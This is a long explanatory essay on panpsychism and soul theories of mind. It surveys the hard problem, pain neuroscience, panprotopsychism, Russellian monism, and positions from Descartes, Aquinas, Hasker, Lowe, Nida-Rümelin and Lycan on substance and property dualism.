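# Panpsychism and the soul: how to judge theories of mind when consciousness is not understood

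## What are panpsychism and soul theories trying to explain?

Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the physical world and occurs throughout it. According to soul theories, a person is, or has, an immaterial subject that is distinct from the body and persists through time. Both are answers to the mind-body problem, which is roughly how a creature made of ordinary matter comes to think and feel. Their main rival is physicalism (also called materialism), the view that everything, including minds, is ultimately physical.

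The idea of a soul that outlives the body appears in some of the earliest surviving texts, including the Epic of Gilgamesh and Egyptian funerary writings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003). Most modern discussion starts from the version René Descartes developed in the seventeenth century. Panpsychism had precursors in ancient Greece and flourished in the nineteenth century. Western philosophers paid it little attention from the 1930s until the end of the twentieth century. At that point a growing minority returned to it because they were dissatisfied with physicalist accounts of consciousness, according to the same encyclopedia's *Panpsychism*.

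### What an instrument can record of a pain

When a woman puts her hand on a hot stove, anyone with the right equipment could record what happens in her nervous system and what she does next. Nociceptors, sensory neurons that respond to actual or threatened damage, convert the heat into electrical signals and send them to the spinal cord. A network of neurons there processes the signals, and several parallel pathways carry the result to the brain, many of them through the thalamus, which filters and combines sensory input. Pathways running down from the brain can weaken or strengthen the signals, which is part of how opioids relieve pain. The woman snatches her hand away, swears, and holds it under the tap.

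An injury sets off signals in the nerves, and it also hurts. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) distinguishes the pain from the signalling because either can occur without the other. Nociceptors, the sensory neurons that detect possible damage, can trigger a shift of posture that the person never notices, and people can feel pain in limbs they have lost. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" and adds in its notes that nobody can infer pain from the activity of sensory neurons alone.

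Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026), in *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, tested how closely brain recordings track pain. They fired 80 brief laser pulses at the back of the left hand of each of 161 healthy people, recorded their brains' electrical activity, and had them rate every pulse aloud from 0 (no pain) to 100 (the most they could tolerate). They repeated the experiment about four weeks later. With pulse strength controlled for, brain responses accounted for about 8 per cent of the moment-to-moment variation in one person's ratings, and about a quarter of the variation between one person's two sessions. The moment-to-moment pattern also appeared in a separate group of 111 people. The pattern associated with being more sensitive to pain than other people reappeared when the same people returned, but it predicted essentially nothing in the new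 group.

Better instruments may improve these modest figures, so the figures alone don't point to a deep mystery. But suppose a neurologist could always tell from the recording alone whether a patient was about to rate their pain 40 or 70. She could then make a complete list of which brain states go with which pains, using patients' spoken ratings as the measure of pain. The list would still not explain why any of those states hurts.

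### Consciousness and its subject

Consciousness here means having experience. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. This includes feeling the pain of a burn, smelling mothballs and hearing a clarinet. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) distinguish awareness of the world from reflective awareness of oneself. They observe that few people doubt that dogs have the first, but no convincing evidence shows that they have the second. Nagel's definition doesn't require reflective self-awareness, so a dog in pain is conscious even if it never thinks about itself.

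A subject is whatever has an experience, as opposed to the experience itself. While the woman's hand throbs, she can also hear the radio, and she is the subject of both experiences. An hour later the throbbing has stopped and she is still there. Calling her a subject doesn't imply any view about what she is. A physicalist may take the subject to be a living body or a brain, while a soul theorist takes it to be something immaterial. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that a mind was only a bundle of passing perceptions. If he was right, there is less to being a subject than most people suppose.

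### The hard problem

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) gave the difficulty about the burnt hand its usual name, the hard problem, which is why experience accompanies physical processes in the brain at all. He contrasted it with what he called easy problems, such as how a system tells stimuli apart, integrates information, focuses attention, reports on its own states, or differs when awake from when asleep. Memory and learning also belong in this group. These problems are only relatively easy, and Chalmers allowed a century or two for working out the details. They are easy because each concerns a function, meaning any causal role that something plays in producing behaviour. For example, finding the mechanism that gets information about the woman's internal state into her speech would fully explain how she can report her pain.

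Chalmers compares the case with genetics. Suppose someone grants that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, but complains that nobody has explained how DNA is a gene. That person has misunderstood the word "gene", because to be a gene is just to do that job. Now suppose someone grants a full account of how the woman's nervous system detects the damage, withdraws the hand, remembers the stove and produces the swearing, but still asks why all this hurts. According to Chalmers, this person has not misunderstood the word "hurts", and the question is a real one. The hard problem is distinct from the easy problems only if this contrast holds.

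Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cortex were the basis of consciousness, partly because synchronised firing might bind an object's colour and shape together for later use. Chalmers replied that explaining binding does not explain why anyone experiences the bound information. Evidence has since gone against a unique link between consciousness and oscillations near 40 hertz, as Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth report, but Chalmers's objection did not depend on such a link. He made the same objection to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which is still one of the leading theories of consciousness. In this theory, the contents of consciousness are whatever the brain broadcasts to its many specialised processors.

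Chalmers took it to be widely agreed that experience arises from a physical basis, and asked why and how it does. Not everyone accepts that he had found a problem. Illusionists, among them Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, hold that consciousness involves a kind of introspective illusion, and that once science has explained why people judge that they have special inner qualities, nothing remains to explain. Other physicalists accept that experience is real and conceptually distinct from any function, but hold that it is identical with something physical. *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, also by Chalmers, calls the first view "type-A" materialism and the second "type-B". More than twenty years after naming the problem, Chalmers (2018) wrote in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* that illusionists were a small minority and that no solution had gained any sort of consensus.

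### Four answers

Physicalists, property dualists, soul theorists and panpsychists disagree about what is fundamental, meaning what exists without consisting in anything further. Each starting point leaves its defenders with something different to explain.

| View | What is fundamental | What its defenders have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Physical things and their physical properties | How processes with no experience in them can amount to a pain, or why people wrongly think that something is left over |
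| Property dualism | Physical things and properties, plus experiences as non-physical properties | Why particular experiences go with particular brain states, and how experiences could affect behaviour |
| Soul theory (standard form: substance dualism, on which the mind is an immaterial thing) | Physical things, plus immaterial subjects that have experiences | How soul and body act on each other, and why an immaterial subject's experience depends so heavily on a brain |
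| Panpsychism | A physical world that is conscious at its most basic level | How basic forms of consciousness yield a human mind |

Property dualists and soul theorists agree that the woman's pain is not physical, but they disagree about the woman herself. A property dualist can say that her brain, a physical organ, has a non-physical property, without taking a view on whether any non-physical thing exists. Biology once had a similar doctrine. Until the early twentieth century, it was common to think that living things needed an irreducible "vital force" in addition to their physics and chemistry.

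Panpsychism is harder to classify. Panpsychists usually hold that consciousness is part of what basic matter is, with nothing added from outside. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes panpsychism a version of one of the older views or a separate position. Idealism, one of those older views, reverses physicalism by holding that matter, so far as it exists at all, is fundamentally mental.

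### Grounding and causal closure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a party at Bill's house to explain grounding, the relation in which one fact consists in others. The party consists in Bill and his friends dancing and drinking. Their dancing does not cause the party as a further event, the way a wizard's dance might summon a spirit.

The difference between grounding and causing separates views that otherwise sound alike. Most people would say that the woman's brain "produces" her pain. A physicalist who says this usually means that the pain is nothing over and above what her neurons are doing, just as the party is nothing over and above the revelry. A property dualist means that brain activity causes the pain, which is something further, according to a law of nature. Many panpsychists agree with the physicalist that the pain is grounded in simpler facts, but they hold that those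 are facts about simpler kinds of consciousness.

Causal closure is the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. This leaves room for events that happen by chance, as quantum theory seems to allow. Suppose a man stubs his toe on a table leg and cries out. The impact triggers nerve signals that travel to his brain, and his brain sends signals to his throat muscles, which produce the cry. If closure is true, this physical chain is enough by itself to produce the cry. A physicalist can say that the pain is one of the links in the chain. Someone who thinks the pain is non-physical must reject closure, accept that the cry had two sufficient causes, or concede that the pain had no influence on the cry. This last option is epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause mental events but mental events never cause physical ones. Many philosophers find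 it incredible that the pain has nothing directly to do with the cry. Some dualists deny closure, and whether it is true is partly a question for physics and physiology.

### Comparing two views without a theory of consciousness

Panpsychists and soul theorists both hold that consciousness is basic, which physicalists deny. They disagree about where it occurs and what has it. On a typical soul theory, the woman at the stove feels pain, while the stove and her individual neurons feel nothing, and the thing that feels is immaterial. A typical panpsychist theory posits nothing immaterial, and holds that the particles in the stove also have some extremely simple experience, though the stove as a whole may have none.

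People who disagree about where something occurs usually share an account of what it is. Chemists who dispute whether there is water on a distant moon agree that water is H2O, so they know what to look for. There is no such agreed account of consciousness. In Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, Tim Bayne recalls that he and Anil Seth listed 22 theories based in the biology of the brain in 2022, and that Robert Kuhn counted more than 200 approaches of all kinds in 2024. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth describe "an uneasy stasis" and cite a survey of the experimental literature in which only 15 per cent of experiments ended up challenging a theory and 7 per cent set out to test more than one.

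The largest attempt to test rival theories of consciousness directly against each other has not settled the matter. Highfield's *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (2026) describes COGITATE, a project in which supporters of two theories agreed in advance on experiments that could refute either one. The theories were global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how richly a system's parts are integrated. The data challenged predictions of both theories but ruled out neither. In the paper Highfield discusses, the neuroscientists Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale conclude that theories this flexible can accommodate almost any result. Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), list other explanations for the stalemate, including shifting definitions,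 imprecise measurements and the mismatch between third-person science and first-person experience. They themselves suspect that the problem is the assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream.

Even a clear winner among the competing theories might not have decided between panpsychism and souls, because most of them concern which brain processes go with consciousness. A physicalist and a soul theorist could both accept that broadcasting across the cortex goes with conscious pain. Integrated information theory is a partial exception, since it arguably implies a form of panpsychism. Still, neuroscience does constrain the answers. The thalamus and cortex are strongly involved in human consciousness and the cerebellum is not, although it has many more neurons. Physicalists have to explain what difference between these regions accounts for this. Panpsychists have to explain why so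 much supposedly conscious matter adds so little to what a person feels, and soul theorists have to explain why an immaterial subject should depend so much more on one part of the brain than on another.

### Five tests

Without an agreed theory of consciousness, we have to judge these views by more general standards. One is explanatory gain, or whether a view makes it less puzzling that a burn hurts. Calling consciousness basic leaves it unexplained, so any gain must come from how much else the view helps us understand. A weaker standard is coherence, which requires only that the view make sense when its defenders spell it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the idea of an electron with some extremely basic experience may be coherent, but treats its plausibility as a separate question that depends on the arguments.

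Whether a theory fits with physics depends largely on causal closure and, for soul theories, also on whether an immaterial thing could move a body without violating the conservation of energy. Simplicity, or parsimony, is a preference for theories that posit fewer things, kinds of thing or laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dualism, the ordinary rule favours the simpler of two theories with equal explanatory power. So a physicalist cannot win on simplicity alone against an opponent who denies that physicalism explains experience. Panpsychists often present their view as a middle way because they hope to keep the unified picture of nature that dualists give up and to explain experience, which they think physicalists fail to do.

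The remaining test is observation. A researcher in Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* points out that a scientist can observe another person's behaviour and, with electrodes, their brain, but never their experience. Tiemann's group relied instead on people's ratings of their pain. This method cannot test the panpsychist claim that particles have experience, because particles cannot give ratings. Soul theorists attribute experience to people, who can, but a rating of 60 does not indicate whether a brain or a soul felt the pain.

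## What do panpsychists believe?

Chalmers (2013), in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, takes panpsychism to be the thesis that some fundamental physical things are conscious, and he reads this as covering every member of some basic type, such as all photons. The word literally means that everything has a mind, but he points out that people who accept the label need not believe that the number two, the Eiffel Tower or the city of Canberra has one. A rock need not be conscious even if its particles are, much as a crowd of conscious people need not have an experience of its own. The conservationist John Muir went further and wondered whether even minerals might have sensations of a kind that humans cannot communicate with. However, few thinkers follow Muir in attributing consciousness to sticks, stones and rivers, according to Wishon, in *Panpsychism, Panprotopsychism, and Neutral Monism*.

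Panpsychists do not usually believe that electrons think. On the traditional account in analytic philosophy, a thought is an attitude towards a proposition, such as believing that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. Pancognitivism, the view that thought is everywhere, has had some defenders, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers now take seriously only panexperientialism, the view that experience is everywhere. Panexperientialists typically hold that experience gets simpler from humans to horses to mice, and then through plants down to the basic constituents of matter.

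Chalmers expects a quark's experience to be much simpler than an experience of redness, which is much simpler than a stream of conscious thought. He adds that nobody can say much more without a detailed panpsychist theory, which does not yet exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* credits Amy Kind with the worry that if the basic properties differ enough from pain or from seeing red, they might not deserve to be called experience at all. This limits what panpsychists can say about a quark's experience, because the stranger they make it, the less it helps to explain human experience.

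### Consisting in simpler experience, or arising from it

Panpsychists disagree about how the experience of basic things relates to the experience of people. Constitutive panpsychists hold that the pain of a burn consists in facts about simpler experiences, in the sense of grounding already described. Luke Roelofs (2020), who defends such a view, compares this with the way particles make up hands, chairs and planets. If the right particles are in the right pattern and exert the right forces on one another, nothing more is needed to explain how there is a hand. Roelofs likewise has to hold that a complete account of the basic experiences in a brain and their arrangement would fully explain the pain.

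Emergentist panpsychists hold that simpler experiences cause human experience, which is an additional fundamental thing. In Gregg Rosenberg's version, a human mind exists alongside the tiny subjects that produce and sustain it, so he must accept both levels of consciousness as fundamental. Hedda Hassel Mørch thinks the tiny subjects cease to exist when they fuse into the human mind. She has to accept that a conscious brain depends on its parts in the ordinary way only until the fusion, after which the parts depend on the brain.

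Emergentist panpsychists take on an empirical risk that constitutive panpsychists avoid. If a human mind is a new fundamental thing, we would expect it to affect how the matter in a brain behaves. David Papineau argued in 2001 that neuroscientists and cell biologists have found no sign of such an effect. Emergentists can say that their kind of emergence is less radical than the usual kind because they derive consciousness from consciousness. This makes the emergence less mysterious, but it does not answer Papineau's objection that the expected effects have not been found.

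### Starting with particles, or with the universe

Roelofs is a micropsychist, and so takes the smallest things to be the basic subjects. This view assumes that facts about big things hold because of facts about little things. Most philosophers share that assumption, which Sam Coleman has called "smallism". Jonathan Schaffer has revived the opposite view, that a table's atoms are as they are because of the table, and everything is ultimately as it is because of the universe as a whole.

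Cosmopsychists combine Schaffer's picture with panpsychism. Philip Goff, who has defended several versions of panpsychism, has developed one in which the universe is the basic conscious subject and human experience derives from it. He does not have to say that the universe is God, or even that it thinks. Its consciousness might be, in the encyclopedia's words, "a gigantic mess". Goff has also proposed that the universe is an agent that responds to value, to explain why the laws of physics seem fine-tuned for life, but other cosmopsychists need not accept this much bolder claim. They can also deny that electrons have experiences, since they don't think electrons are fundamental. Many prefer cosmopsychism because they think it handles the combination problem better.

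### Ingredients that are not conscious

Panprotopsychists agree with panpsychists that matter has special properties that account for consciousness, but deny that those properties are themselves conscious. This definition is too broad because, as Daniel Stoljar pointed out, anyone who thinks that consciousness consists in something else, including an ordinary physicalist, believes in unconscious ingredients of some kind. Chalmers therefore adds two conditions. The ingredients must be distinct from the structural properties that physicists describe, and someone who fully understood them must be able to work out by reasoning alone what experiences they constitute. Many panprotopsychists admit that they have no idea what such properties are like, and Colin McGinn has argued that humans may be incapable of finding out.

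Coleman's own proposal is panqualityism. *A Panqualityist Manifesto* suggests that the ingredients of consciousness are qualities of the kind people experience, such as redness or painfulness, which can exist without anyone being aware of them. He finds it odd that people call this incoherent, since many philosophers think that the redness someone sees in a tomato belongs to the tomato, and they don't suppose that it vanishes when everyone looks away. On his view, such qualities become conscious when they enter into the right relation within a brain, for instance when the brain represents its own states. He must therefore accept that the quality of a pain can exist unfelt, and that awareness, unlike the qualities, has a reductive explanation.

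Coleman's main argument against panpsychists concerns the unconscious mind. People can be angry all day without feeling it, and they keep their beliefs while dreamlessly asleep. If every ingredient of a mental state is conscious, it is hard to see how the state could be unconscious. Galen Strawson, a panpsychist, has likened unconscious mental states to the music on a CD. Coleman replies that a CD contains only the potential for music. He also appeals to pains that wake a sleeper, which he thinks must exist before anyone feels them. This example is weaker, because nociceptors can send signals without pain, so the signals might wake the sleeper and the pain might start only then.

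Chalmers objects to the central idea of panqualityism with the example of an "awareness zombie", a creature that has the same qualities in its brain as we have, organised in the same way, but no awareness of them. If such a creature is possible, organisation does not account for awareness, and the hard problem remains in a narrower form. Coleman defends panqualityism against this in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* (2017), and still regards it as the best hope for solving the problem of consciousness.

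### The intrinsic nature argument

Thomas Nagel and Strawson have argued for views of this kind on the grounds that experience could not intelligibly emerge from wholly unconscious matter. Another argument starts from physics and would have some force even if nobody were puzzled by the hard problem.

Some panpsychist ideas are old. In the seventeenth century, Baruch Spinoza treated mind and matter as two aspects of a single substance, which he identified with God. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought the world consisted of simple, mind-like units called monads, because he could find no other account of what basic things are like in themselves. William James moved towards panpsychism late in life, although he had written the classic objection to it. Alfred North Whitehead held that the basic items in the world are events with some trace of mentality. Chalmers's sympathetic discussion in *The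 Conscious Mind* (1996) and Strawson's defence in 2006 helped to revive the subject after decades of neglect. Much of the recent work builds on Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) and lectures the physicist Arthur Eddington gave that year.

When physicists give the mass of an electron, for example, they describe how strongly it resists acceleration and attracts other masses, and when they give its charge, they describe what it repels and attracts. These are dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, and equations give their strength. Russellian monists conclude that physicists describe what matter does and leave open what it is in itself.

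Leibniz argued that even a ball's shape is a matter of structure, because the ball is round only if its parts stand in certain spatial relations. This answers a reader who might object that physicists also describe shapes, and that roundness is not a tendency to do anything or a relation to anything else.

The next step is to show that there must be something more than structure and dispositions. Dispositional essentialists deny this, holding that a full description of how an electron is disposed to behave leaves out nothing about its nature. Their opponents argue that this leads to a regress, and Russell complained that on such a view "all the things in the world will merely be each other's washing." Flammability, for example, is the disposition to burn, so to know what flammability is, one has to know what burning is. If burning is itself only a disposition, one has to know what it gives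 rise to, and if that is another disposition, the same question comes up again. The opponents conclude that the explanation never reaches anything whose nature one can simply grasp.

Alexander Bird, a dispositional essentialist, replies that the whole pattern of dispositions can fix the identity of each one. Suppose a world contained only three properties. A thing with the first is disposed to acquire the second, a thing with the second is disposed to acquire the third, and a thing with the third is disposed to keep it. Each property has a different place in this pattern, so there is a fact about which is which, even though none of them has a nature apart from the pattern. On this view, the mistake in the regress argument is to assume that we must understand the properties one at a time.

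Russellian monists can grant that the pattern distinguishes the three properties and still ask what the properties are, since three dots joined by arrows on paper would have the same pattern. Dispositional essentialists will say that this question has no further answer. Chalmers calls their position respectable and concedes that it is not obvious that matter has a hidden nature. The regress argument is therefore not a proof. Much of its force comes from the thought that a world of pure structure would be too insubstantial to be real, which not everyone shares.

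Eddington observed that physicists know about matter only through the readings of pointers and other indicators, which give no clue to any intrinsic nature it may have. But people have another source of information about their own brains, because they are conscious. Russell held that in experience we are aware of qualities that belong to our brains. If he was right, and matter does have an intrinsic nature, then consciousness is at least part of the intrinsic nature of a brain. Eddington thought it rather silly to assume that the rest of matter had a nature at odds with mentality, and then to wonder where mentality came from. Panpsychists propose that the rest of matter has an experiential nature too, and Goff defends this as the simplest hypothesis.

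Russellian monists claim that physicists describe only structure, that something underlies this structure, and that this something accounts for consciousness. Panprotopsychists can accept all three claims, and Coleman counts Russell himself as a panqualityist. A dualist could accept the first two and reject the third. Generalizing from brains to all matter is a large step, because brains are a tiny and unusual sample of it. The claim that consciousness reveals the nature of a brain presupposes that consciousness belongs to the brain, which a soul theorist denies.

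### Getting the physical world back

Most critics of panpsychism ask whether simple experiences could combine to form a human mind, but Miri Albahari and Damian Aleksiev ask whether they could form a physical world.

In *Panpsychism and the Inner-Outer Gap Problem*, Albahari (2022) imagines Jim examining Lucy's brain while Lucy eats chocolate. Most panpsychists say that the structures Jim finds were there before he looked, and that Lucy's experience is what those structures are in themselves. But Lucy tastes chocolate and notices nothing like a network of neurons. A panpsychist might answer that the fine structure belongs to smaller subjects, such as her neurons, and that her own experience corresponds to something coarser, like her decision to eat another piece. Albahari thinks this only moves the problem. Only Lucy has access to her experience, whereas the structures are spread out in space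 for anyone to find, and Albahari sees no intelligible way for the experience to make up the structures. In her view, standard physicalists cannot explain how matter produces mind, and these panpsychists have the reverse problem.

The privacy of Lucy's experience may not settle the matter, because a panpsychist can say that Jim's instruments respond to the public effects of her private experience. Albahari's point about space is harder to answer. If two electrons are nothing but experience, the distance between them must consist in some experiential relation between two separate subjects, and it is very hard to say what that relation could be. Chalmers has raised the same worry. Cosmopsychists can answer it more easily, because a single cosmic experience might contain both electrons in the way that one visual field contains two dots, but Albahari objects that this experience would still be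 private to the cosmos.

Her own solution is to give up the idea that physical structure is independent of observers. In her view, when everyone leaves the room, the subjects that had appeared to them as an apple still exist, but the apple as humans see it does not. She also holds that consciousness at the most basic level belongs to no subject, and cites reports from mystics such as the Indian sage Ramana Maharshi. Strawson and many other panpsychists would reject her solution, since they want a physical world that exists whether or not anyone is looking.

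Aleksiev, in *Missing Entities*, imagines a perfect reasoner who knows every fundamental experience and nothing else. Panpsychists who think that fundamental reality consists only of experience, and that everything else follows from it, should say that this reasoner could work out all of physics. Aleksiev doubts it. On one interpretation of quantum theory, the state of the universe has three dimensions for every particle, or at least 3 × 10^80 in all, and no known experience has a structure remotely like that. Some theories of quantum gravity posit basic structures outside time, whereas ordinary experience always lasts for some time. Both examples depend on unsettled physics, so a panpsychist could wait to see whether those theories hold up.

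Spacetime is a better example, because relativity is so well supported. In *Idealist Panpsychism and Spacetime Structure*, Aleksiev concentrates on the interval, the quantity that plays the role of distance between events in relativity. In the simplest case, without gravity, it obeys the equation

(Δs)² = c²(Δt)² − (Δx)² − (Δy)² − (Δz)²

where Δt is the time between two events, Δx, Δy and Δz are their separations in space, and c is the speed of light. Two flashes from one lamp a second apart give a positive result. Two simultaneous flashes from lamps a metre apart give a negative one. The departure of a light ray from a lamp and its arrival at a wall give zero, although the two events differ in both place and time. Aleksiev looks for anything in human experience with this structure. He considers the layout of the visual field, the felt passage of time, the degrees of similarity between colours,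 and the ease with which attention moves from one experience to another. In each case he finds only positive distances, or zero where two things are the same.

A panpsychist will naturally reply that basic experiences may have a structure that ours lack. Aleksiev answers that the structure of spacetime is everywhere, so anything made up of basic experiences should inherit it, as any part of a uniformly red object is red. This is the most doubtful step in the argument. Roelofs holds that human experiences are confused blends of simpler ones, and a blend might hide the structure of its ingredients. But panpsychists of this kind usually reject physicalism because they think introspection reveals what experience is. If they say introspection misses the basic structure of experience, they weaken their case against physicalism.

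Goff has also suggested that the fundamental properties, which he calls "consciousness+", have both an experiential and a non-experiential aspect. Aleksiev accepts that this avoids his argument, since the non-experiential aspect could supply whatever structure physicists require. He then asks what the experiential aspect contributes to the physical world if the non-experiential aspect can account for that world alone. A dualist could accept both ingredients but deny that they are aspects of one thing.

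## What is a soul supposed to be?

Soul theorists hold that a person's experiences belong to an immaterial thing, traditionally called a "substance". Philosophers have used this word for two different ideas, and whether a view counts as belief in a soul can depend on which one the speaker means.

### Independence and persistence

On one definition, a substance is anything that can exist by itself. A dent is not a substance, because it can't exist without something that is dented, such as a car door. On the other definition, a substance is a single thing that persists through time, rather than a collection or series of passing events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a thing could meet either definition without meeting the other. Hume, for example, thought that a perception could exist apart from any mind. If so, a passing itch could exist by itself, though it barely persists.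 Plato, Augustine and Descartes seem to have thought that the soul meets both definitions, so their readers seldom need to distinguish them.

In her chapter of Koons and Bealer's *The Waning of Materialism* (2010), the Swiss philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin defends what she calls subject-body dualism, the view that the subject of a person's experiences persists over time but may be unable to exist without a body. In her view, the subject is the person, an individual that exists as a whole at every moment of its life. It is not identical with any material thing, nor is it made of one in the way a statue is made of bronze. It has a location only in the sense that it is where its body is. She rejects much of what people associate with the word "soul", such as ghostly stuff or an immaterial part of a person that can fly out of the body.

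Nida-Rümelin considers the objection that if an elephant is not its body, a zoo visitor who looks at that body has apparently never seen an elephant. She replies that we see a subject by seeing its body. She grants that this answer needs more work, and it does, because the obvious comparisons don't quite fit. People can see a house by seeing only its front, for example, but the front is part of the house, and she denies that a body is any part of the subject.

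### Souls and their bodies

Descartes held that minds and bodies are two kinds of substance, with minds defined by thinking and bodies by taking up space. Earlier Western philosophers had usually argued that the intellect was immaterial, but Descartes counted all consciousness as thought, including sensations such as pain. If being conscious is the whole nature of a soul, it is hard to see how a soul could exist during dreamless sleep. Descartes concluded that people are conscious even when they seem not to be. Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion and a leading modern defender of souls, holds instead that a person can stop existing for a while and come back as the same person.

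Classical Indian philosophers disagreed about what a soul does and where it is. In the Samkhya school, the soul is pure awareness and has no effect on nature. Nyaya philosophers held that it also thinks and wills. Both schools taught that each soul pervades the whole cosmos. Jain texts state that a soul ordinarily fills only its own body, as the light from a lamp fills a room. The general idea of a soul therefore doesn't include Descartes's view that a soul is nowhere in space. Augustine and Aquinas did not hold that view either, according to historians Spackman cites in *Consciousness and the Prospects for Substance Dualism*.

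Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, started from Aristotle's view that a living thing consists of matter and the form that organises it. Socrates is flesh and bones with the form of a human being, and his soul is that form. This view is called hylomorphism, from the Greek words for matter and form. A soul in this sense need not be immaterial, since plants have one too. But Aristotle thought that the human intellect was immaterial, because he believed it could grasp forms of every kind, whereas a bodily organ is sensitive only to certain things, as the eye is to light and not to sound. Aquinas went further and called the whole human soul an immaterial substance, though an incomplete one. He also held that a human body depends on its soul for its existence. So he did not see a person as two complete things joined together, and scholars still disagree about whether to call him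 a substance dualist.

William Hasker thinks instead that the soul depends on the brain. In his emergent dualism, a brain that becomes complex enough produces a new immaterial individual. He thinks Descartes cannot explain why a blow to the head or a dose of medicine should interrupt consciousness itself, rather than only cut off its supply of information. If the brain produces the soul and keeps it working, we should expect such interruptions. Ludwig (2013) lists Hasker, Nida-Rümelin and E. J. Lowe among recent philosophers who think that subjects emerge and are not identical with their bodies.

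Lowe's version is the least ghostly of these. In *Non-Cartesian Substance Dualism* (Lowe, 2012), he maintains that a person is distinct from her body and yet literally weighs 70 kilograms and stands six feet tall. She has these properties because her body has them, so she and her body together still weigh 70 kilograms. But she does not consist of organic molecules, because she has no parts that are things in their own right. An electron likewise has mass without having smaller parts. Lowe denies that persons are essentially immaterial, so he only loosely fits the usual idea of a soul theorist. He belongs here because he thinks the subject is a lasting thing distinct from both the body and the brain.

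Lowe considers what a person's parts could be and concludes that she has none. They cannot be the parts of her body, he says, because then she would be her body. They cannot be lesser selves, which he thinks exist only in metaphor, or faculties such as the will, which could not exist on their own. The argument about the body is open to doubt, because many philosophers think that a statue and the bronze it is made of share all their parts and are still two things. Lynne Rudder Baker holds that a body makes up a person as bronze makes up a statue. Spackman counts her as a substance dualist, although Nida-Rümelin's definition would exclude her.

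### Death, animals and God

Believing in a soul does not by itself settle whether anyone survives death, because a soul that could exist without a body might not in fact do so. Swinburne has compared the soul to a light bulb and the brain to its socket. The bulb shines only when it is plugged into a working socket, and he knows of no natural process that would move a soul to a new one, though he thinks God could. Hasker allows that a soul might persist after the brain that produced it has died. But the dependence of consciousness on the brain is the point in favour of his theory, and the more complete that dependence is, the more he needs a special reason to expect consciousness to continue without a brain.

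Aquinas believed that the human soul survives death, but he also wrote that "my soul is not me". Commentators therefore disagree about whether, on his view, Socrates still exists when only his soul does. Lowe calls the prospect of life after death "imponderable". A tree stops existing when its parts are no longer arranged in the right way, but a person without parts can't stop existing in that way. Lowe concludes that evidence linking mental activity to the brain could never show decisively that a person had stopped existing. Nida-Rümelin's view allows for every subject to stop existing when its body does.

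These philosophers also disagree about which beings have souls. Plato suggested in the *Phaedo* that greedy people might be reborn as donkeys. Aquinas thought animals had souls that perish with their bodies, and Descartes, on the usual reading, thought animals were machines. Nida-Rümelin's reasons apply to anything conscious, so if she is right about people, she is also right about the simplest creature that can enjoy warmth. Lowe writes about persons. He thinks persons create other persons by bringing up children, somewhat as a potter makes a vase from clay. Chimpanzees raised by humans do not become persons, but he points out that a human probably could not learn to swim from dolphins either. He finds it conceivable that chimpanzees would become persons if they had an upbringing suited to them.

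A soul does not require a God either. Nida-Rümelin says that her view has no religious motive, and that subjects may be products of evolution whom no supernatural being knows or cares about. Conversely, some religious thinkers have not believed in souls. Thomas Hobbes combined a Christian outlook with materialism in the seventeenth century. Early Buddhist philosophers of the Abhidharma tradition taught that what people mistake for a self is a bundle of momentary events, some mental and some physical. They were dualists, since they treated the two kinds as fundamentally different, but they denied that anything in the bundle lasts. Buddhists nevertheless believe in rebirth, and have traditionally compared it to lighting one lamp from another, where the second flame comes from the first although nothing passes between them.

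### Is property dualism more respectable?

Many philosophers who would be embarrassed to believe in souls are willing to say that experiences are non-physical. In the late twentieth century, Frank Jackson, Chalmers and Jaegwon Kim argued for non-physical properties on non-religious grounds, without positing immaterial things. Property dualism came to seem a position that a scientifically minded person could hold. In *Recent Naturalistic Dualisms*, the American philosopher William Lycan, a physicalist, sets out the usual complaint about souls, which is that physics and neuroscience seem to leave no more reason to believe in them than in ghosts or ectoplasm.

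*Is property dualism better off than substance dualism?* (Lycan, 2012) tests this attitude by going through nine standard objections to souls. Lycan thinks five of them are just as bad for property dualists. If it is mysterious how an immaterial soul could move an arm, it is equally mysterious how a non-physical property of a brain could do it, and any conflict with the laws of physics is the same in both cases. Two more of the five, how we know other minds and what makes a mind this one rather than an exact double, would become tractable if the problem of interaction were solved. Other minds would have effects we could observe, and each mind would be the one that interacts with a particular body. The last of the five is that souls have no location. Lycan would put them in people's heads, as Isaac Newton suggested. Kim objects that if no two souls can occupy the same place, they begin to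 look like a special kind of matter.

Lycan thinks the other four objections slightly favour property dualism. They include that it is hard to say what ties a soul to one body, and that it is easier to imagine evolution producing strange properties than entirely new things. Souls may also seem to explain nothing, but Lycan replies that dualists rarely posit either souls or non-physical properties as explanations. They believe in the properties because they seem to be aware of them. He concedes that property dualists have a small advantage here if Hume was right that nobody is aware of a self in the same way.

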